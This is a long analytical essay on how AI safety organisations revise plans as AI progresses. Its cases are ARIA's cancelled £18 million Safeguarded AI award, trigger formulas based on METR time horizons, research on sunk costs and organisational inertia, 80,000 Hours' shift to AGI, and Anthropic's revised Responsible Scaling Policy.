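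At some point Dalrymple concluded that ARIA would more likely than not choose no winner. He expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He still meant to go through with the selection. He mentioned his doubts to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" It hadn't occurred to Dalrymple that they could stop so close to the deadline. He agreed quickly, and the chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the decision on a call.

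The interview, dated 28 November 2025, gives no date for this conversation. Rowstron didn't join until June, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), and Dalrymple's remark about the deadline suggests late September or early October. If so, ARIA took about ten months after the first surprising model to recognise what the trend meant for the award, and apparently only days to decide.

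Some of those ten months were justified, since one surprising model would have been poor grounds for cancelling a large award. But ARIA opened both calls during that time, and much of the burden fell on applicants, as a handful of teams spent the summer on proposals for money that nobody would receive.

The quick decision to stop the competition saved much less time than the slow recognition had lost. ARIA had planned to tell applicants the outcome in November or December, and Dalrymple already expected to reject them all, so stopping around the deadline brought the probable result forward by about two months. Deciding this in April would have spared everyone the whole competition.

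Dalrymple's account also shows that people can be slow to see their options even after they have done the hard thinking. He had noticed the trend and worked out that the award had lost much of its value, but he missed that he could act on this before the selection ended. A written plan that named cancellation as a possible response would have shown him that option months earlier.

Few organisations could have cancelled so easily. The law that created ARIA requires a high appetite for risk, and the agency wants its programme directors to stop projects that no longer make sense. It also doesn't try to spend its full allowance. In the year to March 2026, it spent £152.3 million against a limit of £183.9 million, so leaving £18 million unspent was acceptable. A charity that had raised the money specifically for that project would have had to go back to its donors before cancelling.

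### What replaced the award

Stopping took effect immediately, but ARIA needed most of a year to put something else in place. It moved the £18 million to the tools, which it wanted to make useful for more kinds of systems, and had committed all the tooling money by May 2026. In early 2026 it also reconsidered the applications, dropping a planned second round of grants for physical systems such as energy networks and turning to cybersecurity. It let the existing projects finish.

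ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, identifies the failed assumption. The original plan allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case the gatekeeper would show that there was a much safer way to deploy it than as a general-purpose chatbot. By early 2026 ARIA considered that hypothesis false. In Dewar's terms, the assumption was load-bearing for the applications, and the same rapid progress that ended the machine-learning award had undermined it. ARIA nevertheless reached this conclusion some months after the one about the award. A group that checks one programme against new evidence should check the others at the same meeting.

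Capabilities explain only part of the change. In *Safeguarded AI*, the new programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann attributes the move of the £18 million to the pace of AI progress. But she attributes the new emphasis on making society more resilient to politics, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The leadership had also changed. Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Kathleen Fisher had replaced Gur as chief executive in February. Fisher had earlier created a US military research programme that used mathematical proof to protect vehicles from hackers. She probably didn't start the change, since Dalrymple was already leaning towards cybersecurity in November, before she arrived, but she may have made it easier.

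It is too early to know whether ARIA was right to cancel. The best evidence in its favour is a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites in its new call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). Researchers gave off-the-shelf language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded at 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a programming language designed for this kind of proof), 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. General-purpose models had evidently learned to do part of the job without ARIA's £18 million.

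However, those tasks concern software, and the award was also meant to produce mathematical models of physical systems. ARIA had also wanted the winner to set new standards of security and governance, with a board whose only duty was to ensure the technology served humanity. Better general AI models are no substitute for those standards, and fast progress arguably made them more urgent.

### New terms for the grants

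ARIA changed how it awards money, as well as what it funds, in response to AI progress. In its May 2026 call, ARIA says that AI will bring much larger systems within reach of mathematical proof, and that it is therefore funding work in short cycles so it can keep adjusting its ambitions. The building teams, which write the software and prove it secure, now face very different terms from those that applicants faced in 2025.

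| | Machine-learning award, 2025 | Building teams, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | £18 million for one non-profit | £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team |
| Length of proposal | 30 to 50 pages | 5 pages at most |
| From first call to planned start | 9 months | 3.5 months |
| Length of the work | 2 years | 10 to 15 months |
| Adjustment along the way | Milestones agreed at the start, with quarterly reports | A new target every 8 weeks |

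In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building a piece of software and proving it secure. A separate team then spends a week trying to break in, and in the last week the builders study the results and agree a new target with ARIA. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 38% in eight weeks, so the targets should never be very far behind what AI can do. Over a two-year project, by contrast, the horizon would grow 64-fold.

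ARIA published the call on 20 May with a deadline of 1 July, and planned to notify the winners by the end of July and start work on 1 September. It has since announced eight projects sharing £22 million, slightly more than the £20 million it first offered. It now reviews further proposals every quarter. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* lists the dates for the current round, which opened on 4 September and closed on 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November.

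Cycles this short suit work that a team can redirect every two months. They would be useless for doctoral training, and ARIA doesn't use them for everything. It left its contracts for the tools unchanged, and Ammann describes that work as a set of long-term technical bets.

The table uses these dates to estimate how long ARIA's whole response took, assuming that the conversation took place around the October deadline and that the first projects kept to ARIA's schedule.

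| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring, publishing and recognising | Late November 2024 to about 1 October 2025 | 10 months |
| Deciding to stop | About 1 October 2025 | Apparently days |
| Carrying out the replacement | About 1 October 2025 to 1 September 2026 | 11 months |
| Taking effect | 1 September to late October 2026 | 2 months |

The total is about 23 months, even though ARIA already had the money and staff, and could cancel with a phone call. The last figure understates the delay, because it counts only the time to the first cycle's results, and the new software won't protect anyone until other organisations adopt it.

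### How early to set the trigger

A group can work out how early its trigger has to be in the way the funder arrived at 100 hours, but with the total delay in place of the lead time. Suppose its response must be ready when the time horizon reaches a level R. If the horizon doubles every d months and the total delay is D months, the horizon will double D ÷ d times before the response takes effect, so the group needs

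trigger = R ÷ 2^(D ÷ d).

Suppose a response must be ready when the horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work for one person. If the total delay is 12 months and the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times during the delay, so the trigger is 160 ÷ 8 = 20 hours. The table gives the trigger for three delays, the longest of which is ARIA's, and for three doubling times from the range of METR's estimates and later readings.

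| Total delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 88 hours | 57 hours | 39 hours |
| 12 months | 49 hours | 20 hours | 9 hours |
| 23 months | 16 hours | 3 hours | 41 minutes |

The funder needs a response ready when the horizon reaches 800 hours. Her 100-hour trigger allowed only for the 12 months of policy work. If measuring and publishing take two months, and she needs two more to recognise the result and get a decision, her total delay is 16 months. With a doubling time of four months, that is four doublings, so her trigger should be 50 hours. If she kept it at 100, the policy work would be ready four months late, when the horizon had reached 1,600 hours.

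With a 12-month delay, the triggers of 49 and 20 hours are both above 16 hours, the longest horizon METR could measure reliably in May. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, so a group with a 20-hour trigger could not tell whether the model had reached it.

The nine-hour trigger is within the reliable range, but models have probably passed it, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours by February 2026. A group that expects the horizon to double every 89 days, and needs a year to prepare for 160 hours, should therefore have started preparing by then.

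If a group can't measure its trigger, it can estimate the date. At a four-month doubling time, a time horizon takes about three months to grow from 12 hours to 20, which gives May 2026. But METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The trigger would have been met in October if the true value was 5 hours, and before the model came out if it was 66. The group would also be acting on a forecast, which the trigger was meant to make unnecessary.

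The group also doesn't know the doubling time, and underestimating the pace does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose it sets the trigger at 20 hours and the horizon turns out to double every seven months. The response is then ready nine months early, and the group has spent money sooner than it needed to. If the horizon doubles every 89 days instead, the response is three months late, and the horizon has reached about 340 hours by the time it is ready. When lateness would make the response worthless, as it might for emergency rules, the group should use the shortest doubling time it considers plausible. The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, so a group that expects AI to speed up AI development should choose an even lower trigger.

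A shorter delay limits the damage from a wrong guess. At a doubling time of four months, each month cut from the delay raises the trigger by about 19%. A group can't make METR publish sooner, but it can agree in advance what a result would mean and who may act on it. If ARIA had done this and cut its first ten months to two, its total delay would have been 15 months. For a response needed at 160 hours, it could then have waited until the horizon reached 12 hours instead of three.

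## Why do groups keep to a plan after the evidence has moved?

ARIA's programme director had concluded that the £18 million award would probably go to nobody, but he didn't think of stopping the competition until a colleague suggested it. Other groups continue for much longer with plans that no longer fit their beliefs. Sometimes they are right to continue, because the losses from changing would outweigh the gains. But people also let money they can't recover influence their decisions, defend choices they made themselves, and build organisations that are hard to change. Researchers have studied all of these reasons, though not in AI safety groups.

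### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can get back, so it shouldn't affect later decisions. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival begins selling a radar-proof plane that is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 people, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money anyway. In a second group, which was not told of any earlier spending, only 10 of 60 would have spent $1 million on the same outclassed plane. Sunk cost may not explain the whole difference, since people may have thought a nearly finished plane more likely to work than a new one.

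Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. They gave discounts to randomly chosen buyers among the first 60 people who bought season tickets at a university theatre. Over the first half of the season, people who paid the full $15 went to 4.1 plays on average, compared with 3.3 for those who got a discount. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the second half.

The sunk-cost effect replicates well in imagined scenarios. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) asked over 6,000 people in 36 samples how likely they would be to go to a football match in freezing weather. People who imagined having paid for the ticket were about 0.3 standard deviations keener to go than those who imagined getting it free. Studies of real spending are less consistent. *Tuition Fees and Sunk-cost Effects* (Ketel, Linde et al., 2016) gave students random discounts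 on extra tutorials and found that the size of the discount made no difference to attendance overall. A safety group should therefore expect its past spending to have some influence on its decisions, but probably a modest one that fades.

### Defending one's own choice

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action because it is going badly. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Staw had 240 business students play an executive at an invented company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and the other half learned that a previous executive had chosen. Everyone then saw figures showing that the chosen division had since done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows the average amount they gave the division chosen first.

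| | The division had done well | The division had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen it | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| Someone else had chosen it | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

The students in Staw's experiment gave the most money to failing divisions that they had picked themselves. Staw thought they wanted to justify their first decision. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled later studies in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* and found that people tend to put more into a failing course of action when they were responsible for the original choice.

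Responsibility may not be the cause, though. A student who picked a division presumably thought it was the better one, while a student who inherited the choice might have preferred the other. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-Based Escalation*, took these preferences into account and found that they explained the effect of responsibility. Handing the decision to a new director can help if people escalate to justify themselves, but if they escalate because they favoured the plan all along, it won't help when the new director favours the plan too. This is a concern for safety groups because they tend to hire people who agree with them.

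*Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. Banks recognised and wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers changed, but a change of board members had no such effect. New managers also have another motive to declare losses early, which is that the losses will look like their predecessors' fault. At ARIA, the colleague who suggested stopping had joined after the competition began, which fits the pattern but can't confirm it.

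### Organisations built to stay the same

A group can also be slow to change when nobody in it is reasoning badly. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (Hannan and Freeman, 1984) observes that funders and clients prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Organisations achieve this with settled routines, which are hard to alter. Those with such routines survive more often, so over time most of the survivors are slow to change.

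Hannan and Freeman call an organisation inert if it reorganises much more slowly than the conditions around it change. A safety group that takes a year to reorganise could therefore become inert simply because conditions start to change faster. When METR's time horizon was doubling every seven months, it doubled fewer than two times in a year. At a doubling every four months, it doubles three times.

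They also expected an organisation to be more likely to fail after changing its mission or main methods, because it loses its routines and has to learn again like a new organisation. Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993) tested this in *Resetting the Clock*, using the records of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. A newspaper's risk of closing rose after a major change, and the extra risk then declined. But a newspaper already in trouble is more likely to make a major change, so the change may not have caused all of the added risk.

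### How much of this applies to safety groups?

Most of the argument about safety groups is inferred from evidence about students, banks and newspapers. The best-documented obstacle is specialised skill. Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, reports that careers advisers at 80,000 Hours fairly often see people drop out once they realise how much work it takes to move into AI safety. She also describes a man who took two years to leave global health for AI safety because the decision felt so big. A whole team of specialists would probably find it at least as hard to move, but nobody has measured this.

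Grant terms probably slow groups down too. When ARIA changed direction, it let its existing projects finish. A charity with less freedom over its money than ARIA has might have to continue even projects it wanted to stop.

It is harder to show that groups defend a theory because their reputation depends on it. Several ambitious lines of technical research have yet to pay off as much as people hoped in 2024, and work on them continues. Continuing could reflect escalating commitment or the patience that difficult research needs. Reputation doesn't make change impossible, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long known for mathematical research on AI alignment, moved into policy.

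It is plausible that funders reward continuity, for the reasons Hannan and Freeman give, but there is some evidence against it. Claire Zabel leads work on projects suited to short timelines at Coefficient Giving, a large funder. Rodriguez reports that Zabel wants most people to influence AI companies, work on policy that can move fast, or do safety research that produces useful results quickly.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its focus

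80,000 Hours has published the fullest public record of a safety group changing its mind. The charity, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its output was slow to reflect this. On the Effective Altruism Forum, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that only about 12 of the 38 episodes on its main podcast feed in 2024 had focused on AI.

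Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, announced on 20 March 2025 that the charity would put its new effort into helping the world prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. The charity expected about 80% of its podcast episodes over the next two years to be about AI and planned to publish very little new material on unrelated problems.

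The nine years between the ranking and the change exaggerate the delay. A group can rank a problem first and still work on others, particularly when the first problem seems distant. By 2025 most staff at 80,000 Hours thought AGI might come much sooner than they would have predicted five years earlier. A better measure is how long the charity had been discussing the change, which was more than a year according to Chana Messinger, a new member of staff. The charity credited others in the effective altruism movement with pressing it on whether its plans fitted its beliefs about timelines.

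Some programmes had shifted towards AI before others. Advisers, for example, were already giving priority to people interested in it. The job board could list other jobs without neglecting AI ones, but every article on another subject left less time to write about AI. If staff had been weighing only the pros and cons, the website should have been among the first programmes to change. But staff admitted that the site didn't reflect how urgent they thought AI was. This looks like inertia, though staff also valued the wider audience that other subjects brought in.

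80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that the charity would still go ahead with one old project, a book version of its general career guide, because the text was nearly ready, it had a publishing deal, and the book would bring in new readers. This resembles the radar-proof plane, but the reasons are mostly sound. Only the work already done on the text was sunk. Having little left to do is a good reason to finish, breaking a contract can be expensive, and the new readers were still to come.

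The remaining work was larger than "nearly ready" suggests. The book was due out in late May 2026, 14 months after the announcement, with two new chapters on AI. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* describes preparing for the launch as the marketing team's main task for early 2026. The book was well received, and Hindustan Times' *Why traditional career advice is failing Gen Z* judged it the most original and helpful of three new career books. But a good reception doesn't show whether the book has brought people into AI safety, which is what matters for the strategy.

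### Missing warning signs

The charity said it would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach again. It also planned to identify signs that would show the strategy was going wrong, so that it could react quickly. In the forum discussion, a staff member said the charity would assess how well the new strategy was performing, whether it had unexpected downsides, and whether events were matching expectations.

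A forum user called untanglerfish wanted a firmer commitment, in which 80,000 Hours would publicly promise to return to its broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. Such a promise would have been an if-then plan with a condition for reversing.

80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have published any signs of this kind. When it restated its strategy in May, 80,000 Hours (2026) wrote that it would change course if it no longer thought that making advanced AI go well was the most pressing problem. Outsiders can't check that condition because it depends on the charity's own opinion. The condition also wouldn't prevent escalation, since people who are escalating still believe in the plan.

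Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote of "AGI by 2030" in its announcement, and it now writes of AGI "within the next decade". In a footnote, it explains that it now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. It kept its strategy, which was defensible because AGI within ten years is still a strong reason to work on AI. But the chance of AGI by 2030 had been the first reason it gave for adopting that strategy. Without published signs, outsiders can't tell whether it tested the strategy against the new forecast or simply carried on.

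Keeping the strategy looks better in hindsight. By 30 November, Rodriguez was telling listeners that 2027 might be the last year in which most people could make a difference. If the charity had returned to its broad programme in January, it would probably be reversing that decision now.

### What critics and staff said

Many critics agreed that AI mattered most but thought 80,000 Hours was the wrong group to specialise in it. They wanted a new organisation for AI careers, so that 80,000 Hours could keep using its well-known name and broad audience for general advice. Staff had considered a separate website, and one thought it might still happen, but they felt the change was urgent and a new organisation would have taken a lot of time to set up. Staff also wanted the existing site to say what they believed about AI.

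A student organiser at the University of Chicago expected that his group would stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice. The co-founder of a French charity said he had found effective altruism through the 80,000 Hours website while looking for general career advice, and would have skipped a site devoted to AI. In 2024 the largest share of his donations went to AI. Staff at 80,000 Hours accepted that they might lose people like him. *80000 hours pivots to ai and how ea should handle community* objected that 80,000 Hours had not publicly consulted or warned anyone.

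Another critic asked what would happen to the charity's reputation if AI stalled. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied candidly that its reputation might suffer, and that a stall would probably be bad for its impact but good for the world. The charity's standing therefore now depends partly on AI progress being fast. Staff who have argued in public for short timelines may find it harder to notice evidence that timelines are longer.

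A later critic complained that 80,000 Hours was treating its analysis of the world's problems as finished. Koehler answered that people and organisations have always needed some intermediate goal. She is right, but the complaint has some merit. The charity planned little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, so it will be less likely to discover that something else has become more important.

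### Calls for the whole field to think again

Two months before the charity's announcement, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum had argued that recent events made many AI governance strategies obsolete. These included shorter timelines, Donald Trump's return to office, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and cheap, openly available models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The contributor advised people to heavily discount any plan that needed several years, and considered national safety legislation less promising than before, and jobs inside AI companies, public communication and contacts with the new administration more promising.

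The advice has had mixed results. As the contributor expected, companies now keep some of their strongest models private. But a commenter replied that safety researchers inside AI companies were mostly in a worse position to do research than those outside, and that open models had been catching up with the best ones. By November 2026, according to Rodriguez, Congress had several proposals before it to slow frontier AI. A group that had stopped working on federal legislation in early 2025 would now be rebuilding its expertise.

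*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts from April, asks whether AI catastrophe has become both likely and outside the safety community's control, and concludes that it has not. The series reviews how the parts of the plan that many people shared in 2024 have fared.

| What the plan relied on in 2024 | What had happened by April 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies would promise to pause if their models became dangerous | Anthropic, which pioneered these promises, had loosened its own |
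| Ambitious technical research would solve large parts of the problem | None of the main efforts had paid off in a big way |
| Anthropic would stay close to the front of the race | It was competing with OpenAI despite having less computing power |
| Practical safety methods would keep working as models improved | They had worked at higher levels of capability than some people expected |
| Governments and companies would keep their safety teams | Most teams still existed, and many had grown |

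The first two assumptions had failed or were failing, while the other three had held up. A group working on voluntary promises therefore had good reason to reconsider its plan, much more than a group inside a government safety institute did. Checking assumptions one at a time, much as Dewar's method does, is more useful than asking whether everything has changed. However, the assessment was written quickly, and one reader objected that it described the plan of one cluster of groups rather than that of the whole field.

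### When staying put is right

Switching takes time, and short timelines make that time more valuable. Zabel gives the example of someone who needs three months to learn the field, find a job and become productive. If only a year is left, that person has nine useful months, and each month of delay uses up more than a tenth of that time. Rodriguez uses this argument to urge people to switch now.

The same three months are also a reason not to move. If a person achieves nothing during the switch and would otherwise have continued in the old job at full value, the new work has to be enough better to make up for the lost time.

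| How long the new work will matter, counting the switch | How much better it must be than the old work |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% |
| 1 year | 33% |
| 2 years | 14% |
| 5 years | 5% |

Someone who expects only a year should therefore not leave one useful short-term project for another that is 20% better. The calculation doesn't justify staying with a project that will finish too late, because its value is close to zero and almost anything useful would be a large improvement.

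Changing plans repeatedly is worse than changing once. A group that changed plans each time the Metaculus median crossed two years would have done so twice between August 2025 and October 2026. If each change took three months, the group would have spent six of those 14 months getting ready to work. A whole group also loses things that an individual doesn't, such as working relationships and a public that knows what it can help with.

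### Would a new group choose this plan today?

In 1985, Intel was losing money on memory chips, the product it was founded to make. Andy Grove, its president, recalls in *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996) that he asked the chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new boss would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered that a new boss would get out of memory chips. Grove suggested they do it themselves, and Intel left the business.

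A safety group can likewise ask whether a new group, starting today with the same staff, money and contacts, would choose the same plan. This sets aside past spending and the wish to defend an old decision, but still counts the skills and relationships that have real value. The 80,000 Hours book passes this test, because a new charity given an almost finished text and a publishing deal would probably have published it too. The 2024 podcast probably fails, because a new team that believed AI was the most pressing problem would be unlikely to devote only a third of its episodes to it without good evidence that the others were bringing people in.

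A plan that fails the test may still be worth keeping for now, because an existing group would lose work by switching and a new group would not. In the earlier two-plan example, at a 35% chance of short timelines, a group on plan A should stay there even though a new group would choose plan B. But the existing group should be able to list what it would lose, such as three months to retraining or a specialist who would leave, and estimate how much each loss matters. If it can't, it is probably keeping the old plan for its own sake.

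In an October article listed in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), Robert Wiblin asks staff at AI companies whether events have made their projects outdated. He tells them to move immediately if they have a better opportunity. That is too strict, since the new project should be enough of an improvement to justify the disruption of moving.

If Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are right, staff who joined because they believed in the plan will tend to conclude that a new group would choose it too. The group should ask someone who knows the field and would have chosen a different plan at the start whether a new group would choose this one.

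## Should a group bind itself in advance or decide at the time?

A group can promise publicly to respond in a specific way if a specific result occurs, or it can keep watching the evidence and decide at the time. Economists call this the choice between rules and discretion. The fullest test of it in AI safety comes from Anthropic, which published a set of rules in 2023 and dropped the most demanding ones in 2026.

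### The case for a promise

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott considered a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once people have built there, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build. The government ends up paying for flood defences that a ban on building would have made unnecessary, even though each of its decisions was sensible at the time. Kydland and Prescott called a policy time-inconsistent if it is best in advance but stops being best once other people have acted.

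The government in their model makes no mistakes and wants what the public wants, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone being foolish or selfish. An AI developer can face the same problem. If it promises to hold back dangerous models, cautious researchers may be more willing to join it, and lawmakers may see less need to regulate. By the time it has a dangerous model, it has already received these benefits, and keeping the promise would only reduce its revenue. People who expect this will ignore the promise unless breaking it would hurt the developer.

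Bias is another reason for a group to bind itself in advance. Like the students in Staw's experiment, a safety group may favour a programme it chose itself when it interprets an ambiguous result. If it sets the standard before the result comes in, it can't adjust the standard to fit the result. A promise also gives people a reason to prepare, since a developer that has promised not to release a model without certain safeguards has to start building them early.

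### The case for a free hand

People who write rules early have to guess what will matter later. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late, and Anthropic (2026) reports that the extra days produced better tests. It then extended the interval to six months. It had also promised to build a safety margin into its tests to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but found that its methods couldn't give confident predictions that far ahead. Neither problem did much harm, but a badly chosen rule about pausing development would be more serious.

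Whether a group should bind itself depends largely on how likely the planned response is to be right when the trigger occurs. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a group loses 10 points if it fails to respond when it should, and 4 if it responds when it shouldn't. A bound group always responds. A free group never responds when it shouldn't, but it talks itself out of responding a quarter of the times it should.

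If the rule has a 70% chance of still fitting, the bound group loses 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points on average and the free group loses 0.7 × 0.25 × 10 = 1.75. At 50%, the bound group loses 2 points and the free group loses 1.25. Binding is better when the chance is above about 62%. If other people's trust in the promise is worth another point to the group, binding is better when the chance is above about 46%.

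### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic needed the next level's safeguards and would have to pause if they weren't ready. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined because, as Anthropic (2026) later explained, the company hoped to know more by the time it needed them.

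The promise had an escape clause, which Anthropic widened. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in 2023 only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, a much more ordinary event in a race between several companies.

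Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It did so as a precaution, without having shown that the models were dangerous. The models had passed most of the tests for dangerous capabilities that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low.

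In the same month, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to achieve. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state from the threats it covered, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, thinks that stopping skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model would have been unrealistic in the time available. He is probably right, but Anthropic was still able to change the rule just as it was about to take effect. Its experience is therefore evidence about promises that would be embarrassing to break, not about commitments that a group cannot escape.

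### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving help that Anthropic has tried to block. Researchers prioritized classifiers, which are AI filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, largely because the policy had created pressure for them.

Inventing the filters was only part of the job. Engineers had to fit them into the company's products without making the products slow or expensive. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should get an exemption, and make sure that partners selling the models applied the same rules. These people had different managers and plenty of other work. A public goal that the leadership supported gave them a common reason to cooperate, and the executive in charge of the policy could intervene when a decision threatened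 that goal.

This is an insider's judgement, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Some other companies have since adopted similar filters for biological weapons, so Anthropic might have built weaker ones anyway. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the work deserved as much effort as it got. Still, his account of how different departments came to cooperate is specific and plausible, and he credits a policy he later helped to replace, which is not what a critic would expect.

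The results for security were more mixed. The company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a large model. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it took attention away from ordinary security fixes. People put their effort into whatever a rule specifies, which may be the wrong thing.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

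Karnofsky began pushing for a new policy in February 2025, and version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Much of his reasoning concerns what he calls the grey zone, in which a developer cannot show that risk is low but also cannot make a convincing case that it is high. Anthropic had backed a large laboratory trial, but more than nine months after activating ASL-3 it still had no compelling evidence that its models made biological attacks much more likely.

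Anthropic originally assumed that crossing a threshold would alarm other people too. It planned to add its own safeguards, then use its evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. In the grey zone, it has to act before it can persuade anyone. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused alone at that point would seem to be raising a false alarm, and might make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit.

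He also thought the next set of targets was out of reach. People inside the company understood the higher levels to require protection against theft by states, and the leadership saw a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. RAND had judged that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was currently impossible to meet. Meeting the target might therefore have meant pausing for years. Staff had worked urgently on ASL-3, but on the higher levels they could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope to have more time.

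The prospect of a pause also distorted judgements about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Declaring that it had would have greatly damaged the company and, Karnofsky thought, done the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but outsiders can't put much weight on his view because he was under that pressure himself.

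Karnofsky's last reason was competition. A promise to pause might help if every company would gladly stop as long as the others did, but he believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as a chance to overtake it. He doesn't rule out Anthropic pausing alone in some future situation, but he doubts that anyone can specify that situation in advance.

The main changes in version 3.0 were these.

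| | Before | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No promise to pause |
| Protecting models from theft by states | A requirement on Anthropic at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Thresholds for automated research | One for AI that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one for AI that dramatically accelerates progress | One, for AI that compresses two years of progress into one |
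| Duty at the first of these thresholds | Write an affirmative case that Anthropic has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels | Pursue the relevant goals in a published Roadmap |

The timing of the change to the research thresholds looks bad. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it removed that threshold. The removal could have been a sensible response to a test that had stopped working, or a way to avoid failing it. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model and kept its existing safeguards, so it still faced some scrutiny.

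### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics accept much of this diagnosis but object that people had relied on the promise, in some cases when choosing careers. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. He argued that if Anthropic's leaders could rewrite the conditions whenever they disagreed with the result, the company had never committed to pause.

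In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, but concludes that it broke important promises and made future agreements between companies and with governments harder. In a follow-up post, he finds almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, but it also decides what counts as a good argument.

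Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he had always expected the policy to change a lot, and he says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. He also denies that the company can change the policy whenever it likes, since this revision took a year of effort.

The critics have the stronger argument. A year's delay is a real obstacle, but the people who relied on the promise had no say in the revision and no way to stop it. As the critics also point out, Anthropic benefited from the promise for more than two years, then withdrew it as the time to keep it approached, which is what Kydland and Prescott would have predicted. Karnofsky's reasons may all be sound, but they don't change that pattern, because time-inconsistent plans fail when breaking them looks reasonable.

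Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and may give other companies an excuse. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. It could also have kept the promise on paper and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the danger. They prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

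They also observe that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did less. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They argue that a company that blames competition for this change should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic had. They would also have liked Anthropic to make more promises it could keep on its own, such as having a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

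### How the Roadmap has fared

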